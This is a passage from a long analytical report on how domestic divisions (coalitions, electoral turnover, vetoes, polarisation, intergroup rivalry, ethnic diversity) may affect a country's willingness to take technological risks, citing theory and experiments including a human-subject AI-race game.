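Jack Snyder, a political scientist (not the James Snyder who worked with Primo), built a theory of great powers on such coalitions in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He wanted to know why industrial powers keep expanding after it has begun to harm them. He compared three explanations: pressure from other states, misperception, and coalition politics at home. His cases were early twentieth-century Germany, Japan between the wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States in the Cold War. He concluded that coalition politics explained overexpansion best. The argument runs as follows:

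1. Several narrow groups, such as armed services and heavy industries, each want one piece of expansion or rearmament. None can govern alone.
2. They trade support, and the government adopts everyone's programme.
3. To win over the public, they exaggerate foreign threats and the rewards of expansion.
4. Leaders start to believe the exaggerations, or can't disown them without losing office.
5. Other states arm and form alliances in response, so a threat that began as propaganda becomes real.

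Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, traces the coalition to late industrialisation. Where the military leads a country's modernisation, a small group ends up controlling heavy industry and shares power with the generals.

Suppose three groups run a government. Each wants a programme worth 5 to itself, and every programme costs each of the three groups 1 and the rest of the population 9. Each group would prefer to have only its own programme, for a gain of 4. Since none can get that, they adopt all three and gain 2 each, while the rest of the population loses 27. If foreign rivals then react in a way that costs each group another 3, each group ends up 1 worse off than with no programmes. But a group that gave up only its own programme would lose 5 and save much less, so the coalition can end up keeping all three.

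Snyder's theory applies to what he calls cartelised systems, where a few concentrated interests hold most of the power. The usual illustration is the German battle fleet before 1914. A broad electorate bears more of the burden of overexpansion and so has more reason to refuse it. A country with many ethnic groups and competitive elections could be highly fragmented without being cartelised. Snyder's five country cases are too few to separate the effect of coalitions from that of late industrialisation or dangerous neighbours.

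If the theory is right, a domestic bargain can also change the race. Propaganda about encirclement makes a rival's success seem more harmful, which amounts to higher enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The rival may respond in kind.

*The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) presents an economic model of a country where several powerful groups can use the government's budget to take from the whole country's capital, and weak legal and political institutions don't stop them. When the country gets a windfall, for example because its exports rise in price, the groups increase their claims by more than the windfall would justify, because each knows that another group may take whatever it leaves behind. The windfall then slows the country's growth.

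A technological breakthrough could work like a windfall if it suddenly brings in money that armed services, ministries and regions can all claim. These groups might then expand their programmes faster than anyone can make them safe, though Lane and Tornell's model doesn't cover that step.

In Lane and Tornell's model, spreading power among more groups weakens the voracity effect and raises growth. Under the law of 1/n, however, more districts lead to more waste, at least when the law's conditions hold. So a country with three powerful factions could overspend on dangerous projects because of the voracity effect, and a country with thirty weak regions could do so because of the law of 1/n.

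### Costs left to the next government

A government that expects to lose power may be more willing to take on debt that its successor will have to repay. The economists Alesina and Tabellini explained public debt this way in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990). In their model, two parties with different priorities take turns in office. The party in power can borrow to spend on its own priorities. If it then loses the election, its opponents have to repay the debt, partly by spending less on things the first party never wanted. Debt is therefore higher when the parties disagree more and when the government is more likely to lose.

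The same logic could apply to a weapons plant that leaves dangerous waste. Say the plant is worth 6 to the government now and the clean-up will cost 10 after the next election. The government has a probability r of still being in office. If it loses, it counts a fraction k of the cost that its successor has to pay. The expected cost, as the government sees it, is

10 × [r + (1 − r)k]

If the election is a coin toss and the government doesn't care at all what its successor has to cut (k = 0), the expected cost is 5 and the government approves the plant. If it cares half as much about its successor's spending as about its own, the expected cost is 7.5 and it rejects the plant. A government that is 90% sure of re-election also rejects it, even with k at 0, because it expects to pay the bill itself. The mechanism therefore works only when the government has a real chance of losing and its opponents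 have very different priorities.

Alesina and Tabellini's argument also applies only when the cost falls on the successor's budget. If an accident would kill the government's own supporters, k is close to 1 whoever is in power, and the incentive disappears. Short horizons can also discourage a programme, because the other party may control a weapon that takes fifteen years to develop. The argument therefore better explains why a government would put off repairs, inspections and waste disposal than why it would start a race.

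### Leaders who gamble to keep their jobs

A leader who is about to lose office has little to fear from failure. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, started from the problem that leaders know much more than citizens about foreign interventions. Citizens can't easily tell a wise intervention that went badly from a foolish one, so they judge by results. If citizens remove leaders who lose wars, a leader who is losing has a reason to keep fighting in the hope that the war turns around.

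Citizens need not be ignorant for this to happen. In the model by Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, everyone knows how a conflict is going. Each leader needs the support of more than half of a group of n people, and the outcome x runs from 0 (worst for that leader) to 1 (best). If each person supports the leader with probability x, the leader's chance of survival is approximately

Φ[√n × (x − ½)]

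where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an S-shaped curve. Small improvements matter enormously near the halfway mark and hardly at all at either end.

The table below shows the chances for a group of 200 people. In each case, the gamble has the same average outcome as playing safe.

| Expected outcome | Survival if the leader plays safe | Gamble | Survival if the leader gambles |
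| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 8% | Even chance of 0.2 or 0.6 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 92% | Even chance of 0.4 or 0.8 | 54% |

Of two leaders with the same attitude to risk, only the one who is losing should gamble. Goemans and Fey list introducing a new weapon as one way to gamble, so this mechanism is easier to apply to technology than the others.

One case study is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. They expected to lose a long war and believed that a disappointing peace would lead to revolution, because they had refused political reforms and could reward the working class only with land and payments taken from the enemy. Britain had class divisions too, but its leaders were prepared to give more people the vote and were confident of winning, so they had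 much less reason to gamble.

On this reading, class division was dangerous in Germany because the ruling groups saw power as something they could only keep or lose. Goemans and Fey say they aimed only to show the mechanism at work in one important example, which can't establish a general rule. Germany might also have tried the submarines anyway, since it was losing.

This mechanism encourages risk-taking only in leaders who are behind at home and whose survival depends on the result. A government that is comfortably ahead has reason to avoid risk. So does one whose supporters will stand by it whatever happens, although it also has less to fear from acting recklessly.

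### An outside enemy to unite the country

Leaders of a divided country may also look for a foreign opponent to unite people. According to the older theory of diversionary conflict, a leader benefits from the confrontation itself, because people who feel threatened put their national identity first and treat criticism of the government as disloyal. A technology race could serve this purpose more easily than a war, since a politician only has to announce that the country is falling behind, as with the "missile gap" in the American election of 1960.

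A government can use a foreign threat to rally a divided public only if the public believes in the threat and blames the rival for it instead of the government. The rival must also take part in the conflict, and in the case of war it may choose not to.

The evidence that leaders start conflicts abroad to divert attention from trouble at home is weak. Levy's review *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989) noted that historians had found many apparent cases, but statistical studies had found no consistent link between trouble at home and conflict abroad. Leeds and Davis (1997), in *Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes*, suggested that foreign states may anticipate diversion and avoid disputes with a leader who needs a conflict. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international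 crisis. This counts against the idea that insecure governments generally use diversion, though a few desperate leaders may still do so.

Extreme partisanship may also prevent leaders from using a foreign crisis to win broad public support. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) reports an experiment with 4,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Half imagined a foreign crisis under President Harris, and the other half imagined the same crisis under President Trump. People tended to approve of the response if the president came from their own party and disapprove of the same response if not, especially if they were strong partisans. Myrick saw the same split during the 2026 war with Iran, when a large majority of Republicans supported Trump's actions and a large majority of Democrats opposed them.

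*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) drew on speeches in Congress, opinion polls and an experiment about a threat from China, and similarly found that new threats did little to bring the parties together.

A leader who starts a conflict probably can't unite a very polarised country. But partisans who approve of whatever their president does are also a weak restraint on that president. Polarisation may therefore leave leaders freer to take risks for other reasons, even if they gain little from inventing an enemy.

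### Vetoes make programmes harder to start and to stop

All these mechanisms depend on somebody being able to get a dangerous programme approved, which is often difficult in a divided country. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Examples are a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition government. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when each one is more united internally.

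In a hypothetical example, three veto players must all agree on the size of a weapons programme, on a scale from 0 to 10. No programme exists yet, so the current size is 0. The players' preferred sizes are 2, 6 and 8, and each accepts any proposal that is closer to its preferred size than 0 is. The most cautious player therefore accepts only sizes below 4, which limits all three to a programme that small, although the other two want a much bigger one. If a fourth veto player wants no programme, no programme can be approved.

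Now suppose that an emergency has produced a programme of size 8. Engineers then discover a serious danger, and the three players' favourite sizes become 2, 3 and 8. Two of them would like to cut the programme by more than half, but the third already has the size it wants and can block any change. The veto therefore keeps the country in the race after the danger is known, although it would have kept a cautious country from entering.

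In Tsebelis's theory, adding a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed to change policy, doesn't always make policy harder to change. If the new player's preferred policy lies between those of two existing players, the new player blocks nothing that those two wouldn't already block. An ethnic group or party without a veto has no direct effect either. The difficulty of changing policy depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, which can't be inferred from the number of groups in a society.

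Three things limit how far vetoes reduce risk:

- **Consent can have a price.** A region that dislikes a missile programme may drop its objection in return for a factory. Veto players can then make the programme larger, much as in Jack Snyder's coalitions.
- **Vetoes can free the people they are supposed to check.** Tsebelis argues that officials and judges have more independence when politicians can't agree on a law to overrule them. A weapons bureau with a broad mandate and a deadlocked parliament above it may have nobody to answer to.
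- **The starting point may be risky already.** Deadlock can stop a state programme that needs a budget, but not private laboratories that are already at work.

Vetoes should therefore reduce risk mainly when a programme is new, expensive and public. They reduce it much less when a programme has already been funded for years.

### Promises that may not survive an election

Vetoes should have one clear advantage in a race, because a promise that is hard to adopt is usually hard to abandon. *Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2025) argues that extreme partisanship damages this advantage. Myrick starts from the established view that democracies keep their foreign policies fairly stable, can send credible signals to adversaries, and are reliable allies. All three strengths depend on leaders having to answer to voters, legislatures, courts and opposition parties.

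In Myrick's account, polarisation weakens the checks on how presidents enter or leave international agreements. Voters start to care more about getting the policy they prefer than about how presidents do so, and legislators become less willing to restrain a president from their own party. Presidents can then make and break commitments alone. American presidents increasingly use executive agreements and non-binding political commitments instead of treaties, which need a large majority in the Senate. These alternatives are easier to make, but also easier for the next president to abandon.

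Disagreement at home can normally help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature won't accept a weak deal. But during negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any agreement. The White House had at first expected some moderate Republicans to support the deal, but it did not win bipartisan support, and the Trump administration later withdrew from it. Myrick does not directly blame the later war with Iran on that withdrawal, since nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had stayed in.

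This matters most in an assurance game, such as the earlier one in which a racer had to be more than two thirds sure that its rival would be careful. Suppose the rival's present government is sincere, but its opponents have an even chance of winning the next election and would abandon the agreement 80% of the time. The agreement then has only a 60% chance of lasting, which is below the two-thirds threshold. The present government's assurances can't change that unless it can bind its successor or win over its opponents.

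But partisanship weakens some commitments more than others. Myrick lists investment in technological competitiveness and national defence among the areas where Congress still cooperates across party lines. She notes that legislators have few electoral reasons to call for lower defence spending. A polarised country may therefore keep funding a race while becoming less able to negotiate a way out of it. It is unclear whether this describes today's politics of AI. Myrick also says that the United States is still less polarised over foreign policy than countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Israel.

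### Which divisions predict more risk?

The direction of the effect depends less on how many groups a country has than on what those groups control.

| Kind of division | Prediction | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regions that choose their own projects | More risk | The rest of the country bears most of the danger |
| A few powerful interests sharing the government | More risk | They can pass the costs to people outside the coalition |
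| Rulers who fear losing everything to another class or party | More risk | They are behind and have no safer way to survive |
| Distant groups that each hold a veto | Less risk | The programme is new and needs their consent |
| Hostile parties that take turns in power | Poor control of existing risks | Precautions or agreements must outlast an election |
| Distant veto players facing a programme already under way | Poor control of existing risks | At least one of them prefers to continue |

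The safest prediction seems to be that divisions weaken control over dangerous programmes. Politicians only have to disagree about how to fix such a programme, or doubt that their opponents will keep a promise. Nobody has to want the danger or gain from a disaster. For divisions to make a government take more risk, a particular group has to control the decision and escape much of the harm. The prediction that leaders start crises to distract from problems at home has the weakest support, since insecure leaders don't seem to start more crises in general.

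The same country can also fit several rows of the table. Its parties might be too divided to launch a new weapons programme, its regions might defend the laboratories they already have, and its parties might not trust each other to honour an arms agreement. Counting ethnic groups or measuring the distance between parties would miss most of this, because neither measure shows who can start a programme, who can stop it and who bears the losses if it goes wrong.

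## What do experiments on competing groups show?

The models of races rest on the assumptions that a racer responds to its rival's haste and that hostility makes winning more attractive. Experimenters can test such assumptions because they control who faces whom and how much each choice earns. But they can't reproduce a weapons programme in a laboratory, so applying any result to governments requires a large extrapolation from students or online volunteers.

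### Two strangers in an idealised race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race model into a game for real people. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, playing in 172 pairs. Each player took the part of a company racing another company for technological supremacy. The rules were:

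1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Each round pays a few points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race stops after each round with a probability of 20%, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
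4. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2. In a tie, each gets 50.
5. A winner, or a player who ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

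Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players with a greater general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to play Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

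The payoffs suggest one reason for the first failure. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each expects 59 points. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Allowing for the risk of a setback, that player expects about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60% and about 99 if it is 90%, so the maximum hardly changes the incentive to choose Unsafe once. It has a much larger effect on the payoff from always choosing Unsafe against an opponent who always chooses Safe, which is an expected 49 points at the lower maximum and 12 at the higher one.

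Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment later, after seeing the results of the first two. Unsafe play rose to 64%. The difference from each of the other treatments is barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in regressions that adjust for the players' characteristics and, in most versions, their earlier moves. The mix of players also differed, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% treatment and 23% of the 60% treatment. Nationality didn't significantly predict anyone's choices, but the comparison is still weaker than if people had been assigned to all three treatments at once.

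The most interesting results come from an exploratory analysis of what made a player choose Unsafe in the next round. An exploratory analysis looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance. In the table, a positive number means that Unsafe became more likely.

| Regression | Opponent chose Unsafe last round | Player is one step further ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
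| Simple, plus player's first-round choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions, plus first-round choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered mixed model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The opponent's last move is the more reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice. A coefficient of 0.863 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the preregistered model, the effect would raise it to only 57% and narrowly misses statistical significance. That model accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play, so the larger estimates may partly reflect differences between aggressive and careful pairs.

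The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, although the paper's title comes from this claim. In the simple regressions, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The regressions with interactions let the effect of position depend on what both players had just done, so the table's figures for position apply only after both had chosen Safe. In that case, players who were further ahead were more cautious, but the result is statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that include position, and only barely. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of position in the same regression is −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.17, so being ahead was no longer associated with more caution.

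Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more. Of its four strategies, one always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe. The model roughly reproduces the pattern of the results. But it fits best when selection is weak, so that a player copies a strategy earning 50 points more only about 62% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, so much of the behaviour was probably noise.

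For the claim about divided societies, two features of the design matter more than any of these numbers. First, the risk was private. A setback ruined only the winner, so the experiment can't show how people treat a shared risk. Second, Fernández Domingos and Han didn't vary group identity. Every player faced one anonymous stranger, and no player raced alone for comparison. The experiment does support, with some uncertainty, the claim that one player's haste provokes haste in the other, even without groups or a grudge between them. The assurance game depends on a reaction of this kind.

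### Groups compete harder than individuals do

Psychologists have long studied what happens when groups replace individuals as players, mostly using the prisoner's dilemma or similar games. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that interactions between groups are generally more competitive than interactions between individuals. Researchers call this the discontinuity effect.

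The effect was larger under four conditions:

- The opponent could choose freely, or the experimenter had it cooperate whatever happened, instead of answering each move in kind.
- The members of a group made one decision together instead of deciding separately.
- The participants could communicate freely.
- The two sides' interests conflicted severely.

Wildschut and colleagues trace all four conditions to greater fear and greed between groups. Fear is the expectation that the other side will take advantage, and greed is the wish to take advantage of it. The condition about communication is surprising, but talking probably helps individuals more than groups because groups believe each other's promises less. If so, two hostile governments may get less out of a meeting than two people would. More encouragingly, groups behaved more like individuals when the other side reliably responded in kind.

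A later experiment found the same effect in a larger sample than nearly all the earlier ones. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) had 398 British students make one choice each, without communicating. Some believed they were facing another student. The others believed they were in a group of about ten facing another group, and that a majority vote would decide their group's move, but the experimenter never counted the votes. Among students who believed they were in a group, 74% chose the competitive option, compared with 63% of individuals. The difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), and Wildschut and Insko had not preregistered the experiment.

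Because no group met, discussion can't explain the difference. Students in groups reported more distrust than individuals did, but the motive that most closely matched the pattern of competition was the wish to earn more than the other side. When the sides had equal power, individuals rated the importance of this motive at 3.45 on a seven-point scale, and group members rated it at 4.41. The motive resembles enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team minds a rival's success even if the rival does it no harm. If it is a form of enmity, merely sorting people into groups may raise enmity a little. However, the students rated their motives after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices.

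Wildschut and Insko also gave some players more control than their opponents over what one or both sides would earn. The stronger players competed 80% of the time and the weaker ones 65%. This fits poorly with the idea that those who fall behind are the reckless ones. Having power over the payoffs isn't the same as leading a race, but the result is a reason to watch the leaders as well as those behind.

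Whether group members compete may depend on whom they expect to face afterwards. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports an experiment in which 236 women at a British university played a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant talked to her opponent by video for a minute, then chose whether to compete. Half expected to meet the two people on their own side of the room afterwards to discuss what they had done. The other half expected to leave separately, with their choices kept secret. In the group condition, the two people on a participant's side were teammates who would share the winnings with her. The table shows how often participants chose to compete.

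| | Individuals | Group members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected to discuss their choice | 14% | 50% |
| Choice stayed secret | 17% | 26% |

Groups were significantly more competitive than individuals only when members expected to be accountable to their own group. In that condition, 55% of group members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, while 14% of individuals thought the people seated beside them wanted them to compete.

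Political theory usually treats accountability as a restraint on leaders, and it can be one if they answer to everybody who would suffer from a mistake. However, when parties at home are hostile to each other, a leader who answers to only one faction may expect to be punished for a concession but not for a needless confrontation. The participants were students who had known their teammates for minutes, so we can infer little about a parliament from the size of the effect. Still, real politicians have much stronger reasons to care what their own side thinks.

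### Overspending on conflict

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game*, compared individuals with groups in the kind of contest described earlier. In theory, the size of a group shouldn't affect how much each side spends. Individuals spent more than the theory predicts, and groups spent substantially more than individuals. Spending rose further when members of a group could punish each other.

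The theory predicts that a group's total contribution does not depend on its size. Suppose every member of the winning group receives 100 points, and each member decides how much to contribute. A member who considers only her own prize stops contributing when one more point would add less than a point to her expected winnings. That happens when her group's total reaches 25 points, whether she contributes all of it or four members share it. Larger groups have more to gain, but their members rely more on each other to contribute, and the two effects cancel out.

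If the four members of each side instead cared about each other's winnings as much as their own, each side would spend 100 points, but neither would be more likely to win. Each member would expect 25 points after costs, compared with about 44 when everyone contributed selfishly. The free-riding that Olson described therefore helps both sides here by limiting how much they waste on the contest, and punishing people who contribute too little removes that limit.

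Groups in the experiments overspent even without punishment. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) attribute such conflict to parochial altruism, the willingness to make sacrifices that help one's own group and harm another. To rule out other explanations, they measured people's generosity and their behaviour in conflict in separate parts of an experiment.

These results give some support to the unity hypothesis, since a racer whose members cooperate, or force each other to, can be a more dangerous competitor than one whose members shirk. They also fit the model by Esteban and colleagues, in which group cohesion multiplies the effect of division between groups. But they can't show whether the extra effort would go into speed or safety. The points that participants spent in Abbink and colleagues' experiment only improved their chance of winning, and no choice in the game made an accident more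 or less likely.

### Rivals with a history

Groups formed in a laboratory have no history with each other, whereas states and political parties often have a long one. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) examines how a history of rivalry affects risk-taking, using records from professional American football and a laboratory experiment.

Researchers studied records of more than 2,000 American football games played between 2002 and 2010. Eller College of Management's *Going up Against a Rival Makes us Take More Risks* (2018) describes the two risky decisions they counted. The first was running a play on fourth down, a team's last attempt to gain the required distance, instead of kicking the ball away. The second was trying for two points after a touchdown by running or passing, instead of kicking for one nearly certain point. Teams took more of these risks against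 rivals.

Football games against rivals aren't randomly assigned, and they may differ from other games in other ways, such as how much depends on the result. The laboratory experiment deals with this problem better. Over 140 students at the University of Arizona came in their team's colours and played a risk-taking game on a computer. As the journalist Moritz describes it, their opponent posed as a fan of either Arizona State, a rival university, or the University of Colorado, a non-rival. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that students facing a rival took 17% more risks and that their heart rate rose 11% more, which partly explained the extra risk-taking.

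This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the effect of hostility. Both groups of students faced an opponent from another university, but only one group's opponent was a rival. The result suggests that long-standing hostility can increase risk-taking even when the prize stays the same. It doesn't suggest that the extra risks were bad decisions. A gamble on fourth down may be the right choice, and a failed one doesn't harm anyone outside the game.

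Competition without a rivalry seems to have a less predictable effect. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to play a card game that measures risk-taking, either with or without competition. On average, competition made no difference to the risks they took. Some competitors reacted to it as a challenge and others as a threat, and these reactions had opposite effects on risk-taking. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, but it is evidence against the assumption that people automatically take more risks when they compete.

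Later work on rivalry has looked more at performance than at risk. In *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025) used data on 16,846 software developers in programming contests, with more than 4.6 million encounters between competitors. They examined whether a developer's skill and the danger of losing status change the effect of rivalry, and argue that rivalry can worsen performance under some conditions. In a technology race, hostility might therefore produce poorer engineering as well as more haste, although writing contest code under pressure is very different from running a reactor.

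### When agreement is the danger

A different kind of experiment, in which people have to judge something correctly, provides evidence that a lack of division can be dangerous. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) set up stock markets of six traders each in Southeast Asia and North America. A bubble forms when traders keep paying more for a stock than it is worth. The traders had training in business or finance and all the information they needed to work out each stock's true value.

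Levine and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people to 30 markets. In 16 of these, every trader came from the locally dominant ethnic group, while the other 14 had at least one trader from a minority. The traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded for real money from separate cubicles without knowing who had made which offer.

Prices fitted true values 58% better in the diverse markets. This figure is a relative gain in a statistical measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, so it doesn't mean that prices were 58% closer to true values. The absolute gain was about 0.3 in both regions. When Levine and colleagues measured the distance directly, prices in the diverse markets were also significantly closer to true values.

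Levine and colleagues argue that people trust the judgement of others from their own ethnic group too readily, and so copy their mistakes. Consistent with this, traders in ethnically homogeneous markets were more likely to accept offers, especially overpriced ones, and their bubbles burst more severely. Their mistakes also seemed more alike, though this result falls short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.068). The experiments included 2,022 trades, but traders in the same market influence each other, so the number of markets, 30, is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

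Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, objected that the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of having minority traders present, because all the homogeneous markets consisted of the local majority. Members of a minority who choose to study finance might, for example, be unusually talented. Varma also noticed that the homogeneous markets in Southeast Asia priced stocks better than the diverse ones in North America, which suggests large differences between the groups of traders. A better design would have included homogeneous markets of minority traders.

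Before trading began, Levine and colleagues tested each person's pricing skill on ten imaginary market situations and found no difference between those about to enter diverse markets and those about to enter homogeneous ones. During trading, accuracy improved in the diverse markets and got worse in the homogeneous ones, so superior skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Some other trait of the minority traders still could, such as a greater reluctance to follow the crowd. The missing markets would have tested this.

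In *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014), Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, says that the result shows the perils of homogeneity more than the virtues of diversity, which fits the decline in homogeneous markets. On this view, the presence of minority traders made everybody less willing to assume that the others knew what they were doing, and the minority traders contributed no special knowledge. Levine and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier studies of juries and students. Ethnically diverse juries deliberated longer and made fewer inaccurate statements. Students who merely expected to join a diverse discussion group read the material more thoroughly beforehand.

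Tegan Cruwys and colleagues have reported that people tend to trust members of their own group, so they see less danger in dealing with them and take more chances. This trust is often useful, but researchers in a laboratory where everyone trusts one another may find it harder to notice that a test has gone wrong.

### Groupthink and group polarisation

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink in the 1970s for the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. He based it on case studies of American foreign policy, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Laboratory tests have given the theory mixed support, and cohesion by itself doesn't reliably make a group decide badly. Case studies of disasters are also limited as evidence because they leave out the close-knit groups that agreed quickly and were right.

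Group polarisation, which is unrelated to the polarisation index despite its name, has much firmer experimental support. When people who already lean one way discuss a question, their average opinion tends to move further in that direction. Researchers first noticed this as a shift towards risk, but later experiments showed that groups whose members start cautious often become more cautious. Engineers who all want to launch might therefore decide to launch sooner after discussing it, while safety inspectors might decide to run more tests.

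Neither idea implies that groups are always worse than their members. Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs (2016) describe two contradictory traditions in research on groups, one of which goes back at least to Gustave Le Bon's writing on crowds in the 1890s and portrays groups as generally worse than individuals acting alone. But Baumeister and colleagues stress that groups become more effective when their members have distinct roles. An organisation might apply this by making someone responsible for finding faults, so that colleagues see that person's objections as part of the job rather than as disloyalty.

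### Hostility between groups, diversity within them

The two sets of experiments involve different kinds of division, so their results need not conflict. Wildschut, Abbink and To and their colleagues studied division between groups competing for a prize. Levine and colleagues studied division within a single group of traders, where the minority had no joint account, no leader and no reason to want the majority to lose. The results are compatible if hostility between groups makes people more willing to engage in conflict and take risks, agreement within a group removes checks on that willingness, and a mixed membership can restore some of those checks.

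On that reading, the most worrying racer is one that is united and hostile to its rivals. Its members contribute fully to the race, punish those who hold back and trust each other's estimates of the danger. A racer with varied members and mild feelings towards its rivals should be the safest. The original claim is about societies whose groups are hostile to each other, and the experiments don't support a clear prediction for them. Hostile factions may check each other's plans, or each may push the government to take risks for its own side's benefit.

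This combined reading goes further than any one of the experiments. The groups in Wildschut and Insko's study competed harder even though their members never spoke to each other, so agreement reached through discussion can't have been necessary. In Levine and colleagues' markets, each trader risked only their own earnings, and careful pricing by individuals is not the same as a joint decision to launch something dangerous. Levine and colleagues also describe the record of ethnic diversity elsewhere as mixed, because the friction that makes people think harder can also cause conflict and make collective decisions more difficult.

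A better test would vary both kinds of division at once. Experimenters could form teams of similar or mixed members, pair each team with a hated or neutral rival, and let the team decide together how much safety to give up for speed. A setback would have to cost every team money, including the careful ones. If the combined reading is right, uniform teams facing a hated rival should take the most risk, and adding a few outsiders should reduce it. If mixed teams took just as much risk, the benefit Levine and colleagues found probably doesn't extend beyond pricing.

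Much would also depend on whom the outsiders answer to. A cabinet drawn from several parties has members with different backgrounds who ask different questions. But if each minister has to defend every decision to a party that despises the others, the ministers start to resemble the participants in the 2015 experiment on accountability, who became more competitive because they would have to explain their actions to their own side.

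## Do more divided countries take greater technological risks?

Nobody has shown that more divided countries take greater technological risks. Most of the statistical work on divided societies concerns schools, roads and clinics, so it is better evidence of what governments fail to provide than of the risks they choose to take. The research on nuclear weapons is closer to the subject, but it relies on few cases and weak measures of division.

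### Safety regulation as a public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Safety regulation fits this description well. If inspectors stop a laboratory from leaking a pathogen, they also protect people who paid no tax and people who opposed the inspections. If social division leaves public goods in general underfunded, it may therefore leave safety regulation underfunded too.

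This evidence concerns how well a society controls risk, and it doesn't show whether divided societies are more willing to take risks. If the paralysis hypothesis is right, division also shrinks weapons programmes, so the danger would rise if a programme's inspectorate shrank more than the programme itself, and fall if it shrank less.

Alesina, Baqir and Easterly (1999), in *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions*, explain the problem with a simple model. Residents vote first on the size of a public good and then on its type, such as the route of a road or the language of a school. They know that the type preferred by the median voter will win. A resident whose own favourite is at a distance l from the winning type gets a utility of

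g^a × (1 − l) + y − g

where g is the size of the public good and also the tax each person pays, y is income, and a is a number between 0 and 1. This resident's preferred size is

g = [a(1 − l)]^(1/(1 − a))

and the vote settles on the size preferred by the resident with the median value of l. If a is 0.5, the public good has a size of 0.20 when the median distance is 0.1, and only 0.06 when it is 0.5. Nobody in this model dislikes anybody else. People are just reluctant to pay for something built to another group's taste. Alesina and colleagues add that some people may also value a service less because other groups use it.

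The model probably fits safety regulation less well than it fits schools. A containment building protects every group living nearby, so they have less to disagree about. Groups could still fight over which plants to inspect first and where to bury the waste.

### What the American data show

Alesina and colleagues tested their argument on American cities, metropolitan areas and urban counties, mostly with data from 1990. Their regression for road spending in 1,020 cities had these ingredients:

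- The outcome was the share of a city's spending that went to roads, which averaged 11%.
- The measure of division was the fractionalisation index for five racial categories in the census. It averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.
- The controls were income per person, population, the share of adults with a degree, income inequality and the share of residents aged 65 or over.

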